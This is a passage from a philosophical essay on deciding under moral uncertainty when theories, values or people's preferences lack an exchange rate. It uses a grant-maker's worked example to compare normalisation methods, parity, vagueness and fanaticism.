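# Balancing moral theories, values and people's preferences when there is no exchange rate between them

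## What does it mean for objectives to have no exchange rate?

Many decisions have to serve several ends, and often nobody can say how much of one is worth giving up for a given amount of another. Suppose a government is deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know that the tax would make people alive now consume less and be worse off, while people living later would gain from slower climate change. But they don't know how to weigh the later people's interests against the present people's. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses this case to introduce the problem of how a person should act when the relevant facts are clear but the morality is not. Someone who cares about both knowledge and beauty faces much the same problem, as does someone who must choose on behalf of others who want different things.

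An objective is anything on which one can score an option for its own sake, whether a moral theory's verdict, a value, or one person's preferences. An exchange rate is the number of units of one objective that are worth one unit of another. Given exchange rates, one simple way to choose is to convert each option's scores into a single unit, add them up and take the option with the highest total.

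In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) design artificial agents that learn to serve several objectives. In the applications they have in mind, each objective represents a different moral system or value. Each of these matters, but "no precise equivalence or conversion rate between them can be determined". They therefore take a cautious approach and try to avoid a strongly negative outcome on any single objective. The objectives may also represent different people's preferences, and they say that balancing these implements fairness between those people.

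Smith and his co-authors give two reasons to think that the exchange rate is missing. Moral philosophers hold competing accounts of what makes an outcome good, and on one influential view of moral psychology, a single person's moral intuitions already contradict each other. They conclude that nobody can reduce human values to one value function "in any indisputable way". This is weaker than claiming that no rate exists, because people could dispute a rate that does exist. What a decision-maker should do about a disputed rate may differ from what he should do if there is none.

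### Scores, scales and a worked case

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who has applications for four projects. These are unconditional cash transfers to poor communities (a1), leaflets promoting veganism (a2), local eradication of an infectious disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals (a3), and migraine research that involves injecting rats with one randomly selected chemical after another (a4). The relevant credences (degrees of belief, from 0 to 1) are divided between two versions of utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about the most well-being. One version counts the well-being of all sentient creatures, including rats, and the other counts only that of humans.

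Each theory gives every application a score for choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly the theory favours it. An option is then represented by a list of numbers, one per objective. The last column of the table introduces the exchange rate *k*, where one unit on the all-species scale is worth *k* units on the humans-only scale.

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism | Highest total when |
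|---|---|---|---|
| a1, cash transfers | 10 | 10 | *k* is below 0.2 |
| a2, vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | *k* is above 1.8 |
| a3, disease eradication | 15 | 9 | *k* is between 0.2 and 1.8 |
| a4, migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 | never |

Abdullah can reject a4 without knowing anything about *k*, because cash transfers beat it on both theories, and the leaflets beat it on one and tie with it on the other. The other three applications form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If Abdullah may also decide by lottery, the frontier includes lotteries between a1 and a3 and between a3 and a2. It does not include lotteries between a1 and a2. For example, an even chance of each has an expected score of (15, 5), which is worse than a3's (15, 9).

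The choice between options on the frontier does depend on the rate. Moving from a1 to a3 gains 5 all-species units and loses 1 humans-only unit, so it raises the total if 5*k* is greater than 1, which means *k* is above 0.2. Moving from a3 to a2 gains another 5 all-species units but loses 9 humans-only units, so it raises the total only if *k* is above 1.8. Abdullah therefore doesn't need to know the exact rate. If he is confident that it lies between 0.2 and 1.8, a ninefold range, he should fund disease eradication, at least if adding up is the right method.

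These thresholds don't account for his credences, which makes no difference if he is equally confident in the two theories. If he weights each theory by its credence, then *k* times the ratio of the two credences has to pass the same thresholds. With a credence of 0.1 in the all-species theory and 0.9 in the humans-only theory, that ratio is one ninth, so the switching points for *k* rise to 1.8 and 16.2. Credences can't replace the exchange rate, because how likely a theory is to be true is a separate question from how much one of its units is worth.

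Abdullah can't simply add each row of the table, because the numbers carry less information than they appear to. How much they carry depends on the type of scale, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord distinguish several. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the options. On such a scale, the all-species scores of 10, 20, 15 and −50 would mean the same as 3, 100, 4 and 1, since both lists put a2 first, a3 second, a1 third and a4 last. An interval scale also fixes the ratios between differences, so the step from a1 to a2 is twice the step from a1 to a3. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change what they mean, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. A ratio scale also has a zero point that is not arbitrary. (Interval and ratio scales are both called cardinal.) Some theories do not even order all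 of the options, because they treat certain values as impossible to compare.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take each theory's scores to be cardinal, but they assume no privileged zero point for any theory and no privileged way to compare one theory's units with another's. If we simply add the scores, the option with the highest total therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In the table as it stands, a3 has the highest total with 24, ahead of a1 and a2 with 20 each. Multiplying the all-species column by ten changes nothing in that theory, but it puts a2 first with 200, against 159 for a3. Adding 100 to every all-species score raises all four totals equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

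Someone adding up scores therefore lacks a way to compare their units, but doesn't need to compare their zero points. Zero points matter for rules that treat losses differently from gains. One design principle in Smith and colleagues' work is that combining scores should preserve their sign, because an agent has to judge whether acting is better than doing nothing. Applying such a rule requires knowing which scores are losses, and an interval scale alone doesn't determine this.

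MacAskill and colleagues call two theories unit-comparable when we can meaningfully say that a difference on one is, for example, twice as large as a difference on the other. Unit-comparable theories therefore have an exchange rate. Two theories can each be internally precise and still have no exchange rate between them. Normalisation is a family of proposals for supplying one by equalising some feature of the theories' scores, such as their range.

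### Four ways for a rate to be missing

Writers use "incommensurable" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recommends reserving it for values that lack a common cardinal scale. Other writers use it only for values that can't even be ranked, and still others use it for comparison problems in general. It is easier to ask what people who deny that there is an exchange rate believe about *k*.

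He may believe that *k* has a definite value that he doesn't know. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, gives the example of Clara, who is certain that only consequences matter morally and that pleasure is good in itself, but unsure whether beauty, knowledge or friendship are too. Every theory she takes seriously that counts both pleasure and beauty as good in themselves specifies an exchange rate between them, but she doesn't know which theory is true. This looks like ordinary uncertainty about a fact, and the natural response is to average over the possible rates, weighting each by its probability.

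The result of averaging, however, can depend on which way round the rate is quoted. In the grant-maker's case, suppose that *k* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 2. The average is 1.025, and a3 wins. But the rate can also be quoted as the number of all-species units that one humans-only unit is worth. That number is then equally likely to be 20 or 0.5, the average is 10.25, and a1 wins. Which calculation is right depends on which unit keeps the same worth across the two possibilities. Clara avoids this problem because Tarsney stipulates that all of her theories agree on what a unit of pleasure is worth, which gives her a fixed unit of measurement. Without one, someone who thinks the rate exists but doesn't know it cannot yet decide by averaging.

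Another view is that *k* is only roughly fixed. Perhaps an all-species unit is clearly worth more than a tenth and less than half of a humans-only unit, and there is no more exact truth to find. The leaflets are then ruled out, because choosing them requires *k* to be above 1.8. But the choice between cash transfers and disease eradication remains unresolved, and more research into the applications would not settle it.

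There may also be no exchange rate at all. Tarsney describes someone who must decide whether to kill one person to save five, and who divides her belief equally between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. Suppose someone proposed that she should kill the one if doing so would save at least seven. Tarsney finds it hard to imagine what could make seven, or any other number, the correct threshold, let alone how we could discover it. If there is no exchange rate between Abdullah's two theories either, he can conclude from the table only that a4 should be ruled out. His case seems more hopeful, because both of his theories are forms of utilitarianism and agree that human well-being counts.

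Finally, someone may say that two objectives have no exchange rate because one of them always comes first. Smith and his co-authors discuss such orderings, which decision theorists call lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. If the humans-only score comes first, Abdullah picks a1 because it scores 10 and a3 scores 9, however much good a3 does for animals. The all-species score could only break ties, for instance between a2 and a4. Unlike in the other cases, the comparison is complete, and it always favours the same objective. A softer version gives the first objective priority only up to a threshold. With a threshold of 9 on the humans-only scale, both a1 and a3 pass, and Abdullah then picks a3 for its higher all-species score.

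Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, thinks that values that always come first are hard to find once one compares a pitiful instance of the supposedly higher value with a superb instance of the lower one. That seems right for most pairs of values that ordinary people hold, although a defender of absolute prohibitions will say that her theory is the exception. Smith and colleagues have a more practical reason to avoid a fixed ranking. They want priority to pass automatically to whichever objective has become too strongly negative, without anyone specifying the order in advance.

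### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

The best-known test for whether an exact rate exists is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced and Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later took up. Chang illustrates it with a career as a corporate lawyer and another as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been exactly equally good, any improvement to one would have made it the better of the two. So the original careers were not equally good, and by assumption neither was better.

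An exact exchange rate rules this pattern out, because either one option's total is larger or the totals are equal. When *k* is exactly 0.2, for example, a1 and a3 both total 12, and raising the all-species score of a3 from 15 to 15.1 makes it win. If Abdullah could not rank a1 and a3 before or after that improvement, no single value of *k* would fit his judgement. A range from 0.1 to 0.5 would fit it, since some rates in that range favour a1 and others favour the improved a3.

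An obvious objection is that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and we are just bad at telling. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely, because it concerns what tastes better to you, and you are about as good an authority on that as there could be. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee.

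But few people care about exchange rates between hot drinks, and nobody has that kind of authority over careers or moral theories. For such cases, Chang gives the example of an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent of two candidates. After long and careful study, the members judge that neither has shown more talent than the other. She argues that their care gives them positive evidence for this judgment, so they are not just reporting a lack of evidence. Anyone who attributes the judgment to ignorance has to explain why careful people so regularly get such comparisons wrong.

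She also gives a version that does not rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. It assumes that, for some very different careers, one dollar of salary can never turn the worse career into the better one. The legal career is better than the philosophical career if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough, so at some salary in between it must be neither. The two careers cannot be equal at that salary. If they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would turn the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the assumption.

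Chang's argument looks like the old puzzle about baldness, in which one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald, so everybody turns out to be bald. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but denies that her argument has that form. Much of the later debate is about whether she is right.

### Parity or vagueness

Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this relation being "on a par". Most philosophers have concluded that such options are incomparable, which she thinks wrongly assumes that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. In her main example, she supposes that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative and that neither is more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, each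 slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. If a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable with every sculptor further up the series, including Michelangelo.

Parity would help decision-makers because options on a par are comparable, and many philosophers hold that one can justify a choice between two options only if they are comparable. But parity would not provide an exchange rate. Chang points out that standard utility functions, which assign each option one number, have trouble representing parity.

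Other philosophers doubt that the small-improvement argument reveals any new relation. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), argues that it fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The Case for Comparability* (2020), go further, arguing that all comparative expressions in natural language obey a principle which, applied to "better", implies that one of two things is always at least as good as the other. They write in a companion paper that the supposed counterexamples show at most that one option is not *definitely* at least as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson, in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024), reject one set of their arguments, which assumes that anything good is better than anything that is not good.

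Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* works out the vagueness view in the most detail. We can compare a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those near the purple end definitely are not, and some in between are borderline cases. We could draw the line in many places, and Broome, following a standard theory of vagueness, calls each way of drawing it a sharpening. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. In Abdullah's case, each value of *k* in a rough range would be one sharpening of "better". It would be definitely true that one of the four applications has the highest total or ties for it, but for some ranges there would be no definite truth about which one.

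Broome once supported this view with what he calls the collapsing principle. If X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is no better than X, then Y has the higher standing and should count as definitely better. He now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In Luke Elson's counterexample, he prefers a holiday in any large country to one in any country that is not large, and cares about size in no other way. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, and therefore definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely a better destination than France, and therefore that France is definitely not large. Elson still shares Broome's conclusion, and defends it without the principle in *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017). Rabinowicz,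 in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out genuine incommensurability and offers a model that allows both.

Broome's better argument concerns a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces. In Broome's version, the student first turns down a fairly safe passage in order to stay, then accepts a more dangerous passage the next day. Each choice looks permissible by itself, yet he ends up with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safer one, which was definitely better. The vagueness view can explain this. On every sharpening, either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous passage, so he definitely made a wrong choice, though there may be no answer as to which one it was. Broome argues that it would be much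 harder to say where the student went wrong if the options were neither better nor worse in some firmer sense than vagueness.

Chang is not persuaded, and argues in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that stipulation settles vague cases but not hard ones. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the matter by arbitrarily stipulating that he is. But if you cannot rank a career in investment banking against one in interior design, stipulating that banking is better leaves the question of how they compare just as open. She calls what is left over "resolutional remainder", and thinks it appears even when little is at stake, as when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings. Her point has some force against Abdullah setting an exchange rate by stipulation. If he announced that an all-species unit is worth exactly one humans-only unit and funded the disease programme on that basis,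 an applicant could reasonably ask why the rate was not 0.1, and his stipulation would not answer the question.

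## Can an exchange rate be built from the theories themselves?

The most popular rule for acting under moral uncertainty takes an exchange rate for granted. It tells you to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, you multiply every theory's score by your credence in that theory and add up the results, and then you pick the option with the highest sum. For an option A and theories 1, 2 and so on, the sum is

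*p*₁ × CW₁(A) + *p*₂ × CW₂(A) + …

where *p*₁ is your credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain, uses the same calculation with possible states of the world in place of theories.

MacAskill and colleagues argue for the rule partly from the failure of a simpler one, "my favourite theory", which is to follow whichever theory you find most likely. They describe Susan, who is evenly divided on whether chimpanzee welfare matters morally. One of her options is permissible if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong. A credence-weighted sum can select it, but a rule of always following a single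 theory can't.

They also argue that moral uncertainty does not need a rule of its own. Suppose Sophie is sure that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two doubts called for different rules, it could be very important for her to find out which one she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. Moral claims can be assigned probabilities even if moral truths could not have been otherwise. The thousandth decimal digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but if you haven't worked it out, it is still reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

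Even if these arguments succeed, the sum is meaningless until someone specifies how the theories' units compare. Some philosophers set the exchange rate by equalising a statistical feature of the theories' scores. Others look for content that the theories share, or use the chooser's own judgements to set the rate.

### Giving every theory the same influence

Ted Lockhart made the first such proposal in 2000. In each choice, he treats every theory's best available option as equally choiceworthy, and does the same for every theory's worst, so all the theories' scores have the same range. Suppose Abdullah, the grant-maker from the previous section, has equal credence in his two theories and is considering three applications. Cash transfers (a1), vegan leaflets (a2) and disease eradication (a3) score 10, 20 and 15 on all-species utilitarianism and 10, 0 and 9 on humans-only utilitarianism. Both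 sets of scores have a range of 10, so the exchange rate *k* is 1 and disease eradication wins.

Lockhart defended his rule as a way to treat competing theories fairly, just as an election counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. He also thought it was arbitrary to equalise the gap between the best and worst options, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one.

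MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness can't tell us how much the theories' units are really worth. But you still have to act when there is no fact about how two theories compare, and they want a procedure that doesn't favour either one. Choosing a point of comparison by hand can easily do so. If you equate the units of total and average utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will settle almost every question about population, because real decisions involve billions of people. If you equate them in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism will instead.

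They prefer to equalise variance, a proposal that MacAskill and Ord developed with Owen Cotton-Barratt. The variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. You divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation before adding them together. For Abdullah's three applications, the standard deviation is about 4.08 on the all-species scale and 4.50 on the humans-only scale. That makes *k* about 1.10, and a3 has the highest total again.

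Their first argument is geometric. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice. If we treat a theory's scores as a point in a space with one dimension per option, we can measure the theory's influence by that point's distance from the nearest point where all the scores are equal. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores.

The second argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose you have no idea how your credence will be spread over the theories. If your credence in one theory then rises slightly, your choices should become slightly better by that theory's standards. On this reading, theories have equal influence if the improvement is the same size whichever theory gains the credence. Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalisation achieves this, provided that you use the same normalisation to make the choice and to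 measure the improvement. Both arguments assume that equal influence is the right aim, so they don't help someone who thinks that one theory's stakes really are higher.

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, gives every theory the same total to distribute over the options. He imagines a parliament of theories in which each faction's number of votes depends only on credence. The method divides each score by the sum of that theory's scores. Abdullah's columns add up to 45 and 19, so *k* is 19/45, or about 0.42, and a3 wins again.

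Leicht thinks his method, unlike Lockhart's, leaves room for differences in stakes. He compares a world of a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each and a world of a hundred people with 101 units each. Under total utilitarianism, almost all of 100 votes go to the first world, while under average utilitarianism they split 49.75 to 50.25. The first world therefore wins if your credence in total utilitarianism is above about 0.5%.

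But this depends on where zero is. If we measured well-being from 100 instead, average utilitarianism would give all its votes to the second world, and the difference in stakes would disappear. In Abdullah's case, adding 100 to every all-species score raises the sum from 45 to 345 and cuts *k* to about 0.055, so a1 wins, even though the two sets of scores mean the same thing on an interval scale. Leicht replies that most theories with numerical scores include some information about zero points or ratios, and that for a theory without it, the choice of zero can represent the stakes. That doesn't help Abdullah, whose theories have no privileged zero point on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's assumptions.

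### A hopeless option that changes the winner

Now suppose Abdullah also considers the fourth application, migraine research on rats (a4), which scores −50 on the all-species theory and 0 on the humans-only theory. Cash transfers (a1) beat it on both theories, so he won't fund it. But the all-species scores now run from −50 to 20, a range of 70, while the humans-only range is still 10. The exchange rate *k* therefore falls to 10/70, or about 0.14. Cash transfers beat disease eradication (a3) whenever *k* is below 0.2, so Abdullah switches from disease eradication to cash transfers. The table gives each theory's worst option 0 and its best option 1, and then averages the two columns.

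| Application | All-species | Humans-only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, cash transfers | 0.857 | 1 | 0.929 |
| a2, vegan leaflets | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| a3, disease eradication | 0.929 | 0.9 | 0.914 |
| a4, migraine research on rats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equalising variance gives the same result. With a4 included, the standard deviation of the all-species scores rises from 4.08 to 28.4, while that of the humans-only scores rises only from 4.50 to 4.76. The rate drops to about 0.17, and a1 wins. Leicht's method doesn't allow negative scores, so Abdullah would first have to add at least 50 to the all-species column. If he adds exactly 50, the column sums to 195, *k* is about 0.10, and a1 wins again. The shift alone produces this result, because a4 now scores 0 on both theories and adds nothing to either sum.

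Under range and variance normalisation, the switch happens because each theory has a fixed amount of influence over the whole menu. Once a4 is added, most of the all-species theory's influence goes into separating a4 from the other options, and little is left for ranking the three serious applications. It seems perverse that adding a proposal that is terrible for animals leads Abdullah to fund the project that does less for them.

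MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that normalising over the available options violates what they call Contraction Consistency, which implies that removing options you wouldn't have chosen should not change your choice. They consider two reasons to care about this and find neither compelling. One is that someone could exploit an inconsistent chooser through a series of trades, but they think such arguments are dubious. The other is that election rules that violate the principle encourage voters to misreport their preferences, but this doesn't apply to moral theories because they can't misreport anything.

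But Abdullah can lose out even when no one exploits him. Tarsney notes that Lockhart's rule can require a course of action that is worse on every theory than an available alternative. Suppose that this year all four applications arrive, so Abdullah funds cash transfers. Next year the rat research is gone, and the best disease programme on offer is slightly weaker, scoring 14 and 8. Cash transfers and leaflets score the same as before. Both ranges are 10 again, so the rate is back to 1 and he funds the disease programme. Over the two years his grants score 24 on the all-species scale and 18 on the humans-only scale. If he had funded the disease programme this year and cash transfers next year, they would have scored 25 and 19. Variance normalisation leads to the same loss. He could avoid it by treating both years as a single decision, but only if he knew next year's applications in advance.

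An obvious repair is to normalise over only the Pareto frontier, so that options like a4 don't affect the rate. This restores *k* to 1 in the original case, and a3 wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the same restriction as a possible way to set the starting point in their bargaining approach.

But it helps only as long as some other option beats the terrible one on every theory. Suppose a reviewer finds that the migraine research (a4) would do slightly more for humans than cash transfers would, and raises its humans-only score from 0 to 11. Now a4 is on the frontier, because nothing beats it on that scale. The ranges are 70 and 11, *k* is about 0.16, and a1 wins again, although a4 is still far from being chosen. If a4's humans-only score had been 10, it would have stayed off the frontier and a3 would have won, but a score of 10.01 would have been enough to make a1 win. It is hard to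 see why the choice between a1 and a3 should depend on such a small difference in an option that Abdullah will reject anyway.

The other repair is to normalise over all conceivable options, available or not. The rate then stays the same from one decision to the next, so a4 can't change it and the two-year loss can't happen. Sepielli described a version of Lockhart's rule that works this way, though he did not endorse it. As Tarsney reports, this version doesn't apply to most forms of consequentialism, which have no best or worst conceivable option because you can always add another happy or miserable person to a world.

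Variance can cope with many theories of this kind, but it needs a measure, a rule that says how large a share of the space of possibilities each option takes up. It needs one even for ordinary menus, since otherwise the result depends on how finely we divide the options. For example, take the four-way choice in which a1 wins under variance normalisation. If the leaflets and the disease programme each come in three equally good versions, and Abdullah counts every version separately, *k* rises from 0.17 to 0.21 and a3 wins. With a measure, the three versions share the weight of the original option and nothing changes. (Range normalisation doesn't have this problem, because repeating a score doesn't change the highest or the lowest.)

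Equal weights are a reasonable default for a menu of four applications, but it is much harder to say how to weight every conceivable act. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise over the available options, partly because people can at least roughly list those, while nobody can estimate a theory's variance over everything conceivable. This gives Abdullah a rate he can calculate, although it changes with the menu. They concede that someone who finds Contraction Consistency compelling could reasonably normalise over every conceivable act instead. The rate would then be stable, but Abdullah would have no way of calculating it.

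### Common ground between theories

Normalisation uses only the pattern of the scores, but Abdullah also knows that both of his theories count human well-being. Suppose a score of 0 means making no grant, and cash transfers affect only humans. Both theories then give cash transfers a score of 10 for the same benefit to the same people, which suggests that one unit is worth the same on each and that *k* is 1. The rat research does not affect this rate. With *k* at 1, a3 has the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever Abdullah's credence in the all-species theory is between about 17 and 64 per cent.

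Tarsney defends comparisons of this kind. In the simplest version of his example, Clara has credence *p* in a theory on which only pleasure is good in itself, and credence 1 − *p* in a theory on which both pleasure and beauty are. He defines a unit of beauty as the amount that is as valuable as one unit of pleasure on the second theory. If pleasure has the same value on both theories, the expected value of an option is its units of pleasure plus (1 − *p*) times its units of beauty. If *p* is 0.75, Clara should count a unit of beauty as worth a quarter of a unit of pleasure.

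Sometimes the content that two theories share gives only a range of exchange rates. In an example of Tarsney's, Simone divides her credence between classical utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of well-being. The second theory might give badly-off people more weight than utilitarianism does, or it might give well-off people less. If nothing in the theory settles which, the value it assigns to helping the badly off is somewhere between one and two times the value utilitarianism assigns. That range will often be enough to settle a decision.

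MacAskill and colleagues use pairs of theories like Abdullah's to argue that normalisation cannot show how theories really compare. Their example has three possible worlds: one with nobody, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 animals. The all-species theory counts an animal as half as valuable as a human, so the worlds' natural scores are 0, 100 and 500 on that theory and 0, 100 and 100 on the humans-only theory. Equalising the ranges shrinks the all-species scores to 0, 20 and 100. Each human would then be worth only a fifth as much on the all-species theory as on the humans-only theory, and someone who moved from one theory to the other would have no reason to accept that.

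They add that two theories can have the same pattern of scores but differ in their stakes. Suppose Sophie used to think that her family mattered more than strangers, and now thinks that everyone matters equally. She may have decided that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as she always thought her family did. These two possible new views rank all options the same way, with the same ratios between differences, but more is at stake on the second. A method that uses only the pattern of scores therefore can't distinguish them.

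A weakness of the common-ground approach is that different pieces of shared content can imply different rates. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine someone who divides her credence equally between three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If shared goods always keep their value from one theory to the next, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that goods keep their value unless the person has a belief that explains why they don't, and that she would be irrational to hold these three theories without such a belief. His critics object that this assumes value can be compared across theories, which sceptics deny.

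The approach also fails when theories have too little in common. Tarsney therefore suggests sorting theories into comparability classes, within which units can be compared. Someone torn between several forms of utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing could weigh the forms of utilitarianism against each other, then perhaps make her best guess between utilitarianism and the prohibition. This is sensible, but it leaves out the cases where people most want an exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues hope to compare more theories by using a universal scale of choiceworthiness. We can ask whether one physical theory assigns an object more mass than another does, and they see no reason why the same question about choiceworthiness should be meaningless. The scale would make comparisons possible in principle, but a chooser would still have to find out where each theory places her options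 on it.

### Letting the chooser set the rate

Jacob Ross suggested inferring the exchange rate from judgements about what it would be rational to do under particular credences, rather than the other way round. On constructivist accounts, these judgements are also what makes the rate correct.

Abdullah could do this by asking himself what credence in the all-species theory would make him indifferent between cash transfers and disease eradication. Moving from a1 to a3 gains 5 all-species units and loses 1 humans-only unit, so at a credence of *p* he is indifferent when 5*pk* equals 1 − *p*. This makes *k* equal to 1 if he is indifferent at a credence of one sixth, 0.2 if at one half, and 1.8 if at one tenth. His answer gives him a rate for every other choice involving the same two theories, and the rate doesn't change when a4 becomes an option.

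MacAskill and colleagues think that inferring the exchange rate from judgements about what to do, as Ross's method does, gets the order of explanation backwards. In their example, Kate has 80 per cent credence in common-sense views about spending her money and 20 per cent in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of it to the very poor. It seems right for her to give because we already see that more is at stake if Singer is correct, so we don't learn about the stakes from the judgement that she should give. Tarsney similarly complains that Ross's method doesn't explain why the inferred rate holds.

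Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to discover how the theories compare. They matter less to someone who has concluded that there is nothing to discover and only wants to be consistent. That person can still use the rate from one carefully considered choice to check their other choices, but can't offer it as a justification any more than they could a rate they had stipulated.

### Fanaticism

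Even with an accurate exchange rate, a theory with high enough stakes settles the choice when your credence in it is tiny. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is true and that he should lie, but he has a 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If we represent that by giving the lie a score of minus infinity, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and would be for any credence above zero.

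Ross considered accepting this conclusion and suggested that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such a theory. MacAskill and his co-authors reject both replies. Some serious philosophers seem to have been absolutists, so being almost certain that they were wrong looks overconfident. Accepting the conclusion doesn't work either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die. Both of his options then have a chance of being infinitely wrong, so the rule gives no answer.

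Even when the stakes are finite, a theory you think very improbable can determine what you should do. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If a unit of total well-being is worth a unit of average well-being, you should adopt the policy unless you are more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in average utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues don't accept results like this as an argument against comparing theories, because they regard such fanaticism as an unsolved problem for decision theory in general, which also arises when only the facts are uncertain. For example, before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation of expected utility until physicists had ruled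 it out, but nobody would have responded by treating the end of the world as less bad.

Normalising over the available options does limit fanaticism. If every theory's scores range from 0 to 1, a theory with a credence of 1 per cent can change the gap between two options by at most 0.01. In the four-way choice above, a1 leads a3 by about 0.014, so a third theory with a credence of 1 per cent couldn't put a3 ahead however strongly it favoured a3, although one with 2 per cent could. Variance normalisation also sets a limit, but a looser one that grows with the number of options.

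This protection has a serious drawback. When there are only two options, equalising range or variance makes the gap between them the same size on every theory that ranks one above the other, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Doug therefore lies, as he should. But someone with 51 per cent credence that an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 49 per cent credence that it is a grave wrong, will also go ahead with it. The main attraction of maximising expected choiceworthiness was that it avoided this kind of recklessness. If the two theories really are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues can reply that there is no fact about which theory's stakes are higher, but they can't say this about theories with as much in common as Abdullah's.

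Leicht accepts that his method limits how much weight a theory with very high stakes can have, but thinks avoiding fanaticism justifies the limit. Where the limit seems too strict, he suggests that people might have a higher credence in consequentialism for decisions about the far future than for everyday ones. But the fact that a decision affects more people is not evidence that consequentialism is true, and adjusting credences to reflect the stakes uses them as a substitute for the missing exchange rate.

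Normalising over all conceivable options can even produce fanaticism where there was none. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a bounded utilitarianism, whose scores run from the value of saving 10 billion lives down to that of forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Her other 1 per cent is in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. If both theories have the same range, a single lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as the utilitarian's worst catastrophe. Sophie must then tell the truth to a murderer who comes to her door looking for her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 per cent. Equalising variance makes this less extreme, because a theory that puts nearly all acts at one end of its scale or the other has a large standard deviation for its range, so its scores shrink more. But neither method can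 handle a score of minus infinity, which makes both the range and the variance infinite. Someone must first replace that score with a finite number or treat the theory as only a ranking.

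## Does rational choice require an exchange rate anyway?

Suppose Abdullah decides that none of these methods gives him a rate he can defend, so he judges each year's applications as they come. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 suggests that his choices will still fit some exchange rate if they meet a few standard conditions, even if he has never thought about one.

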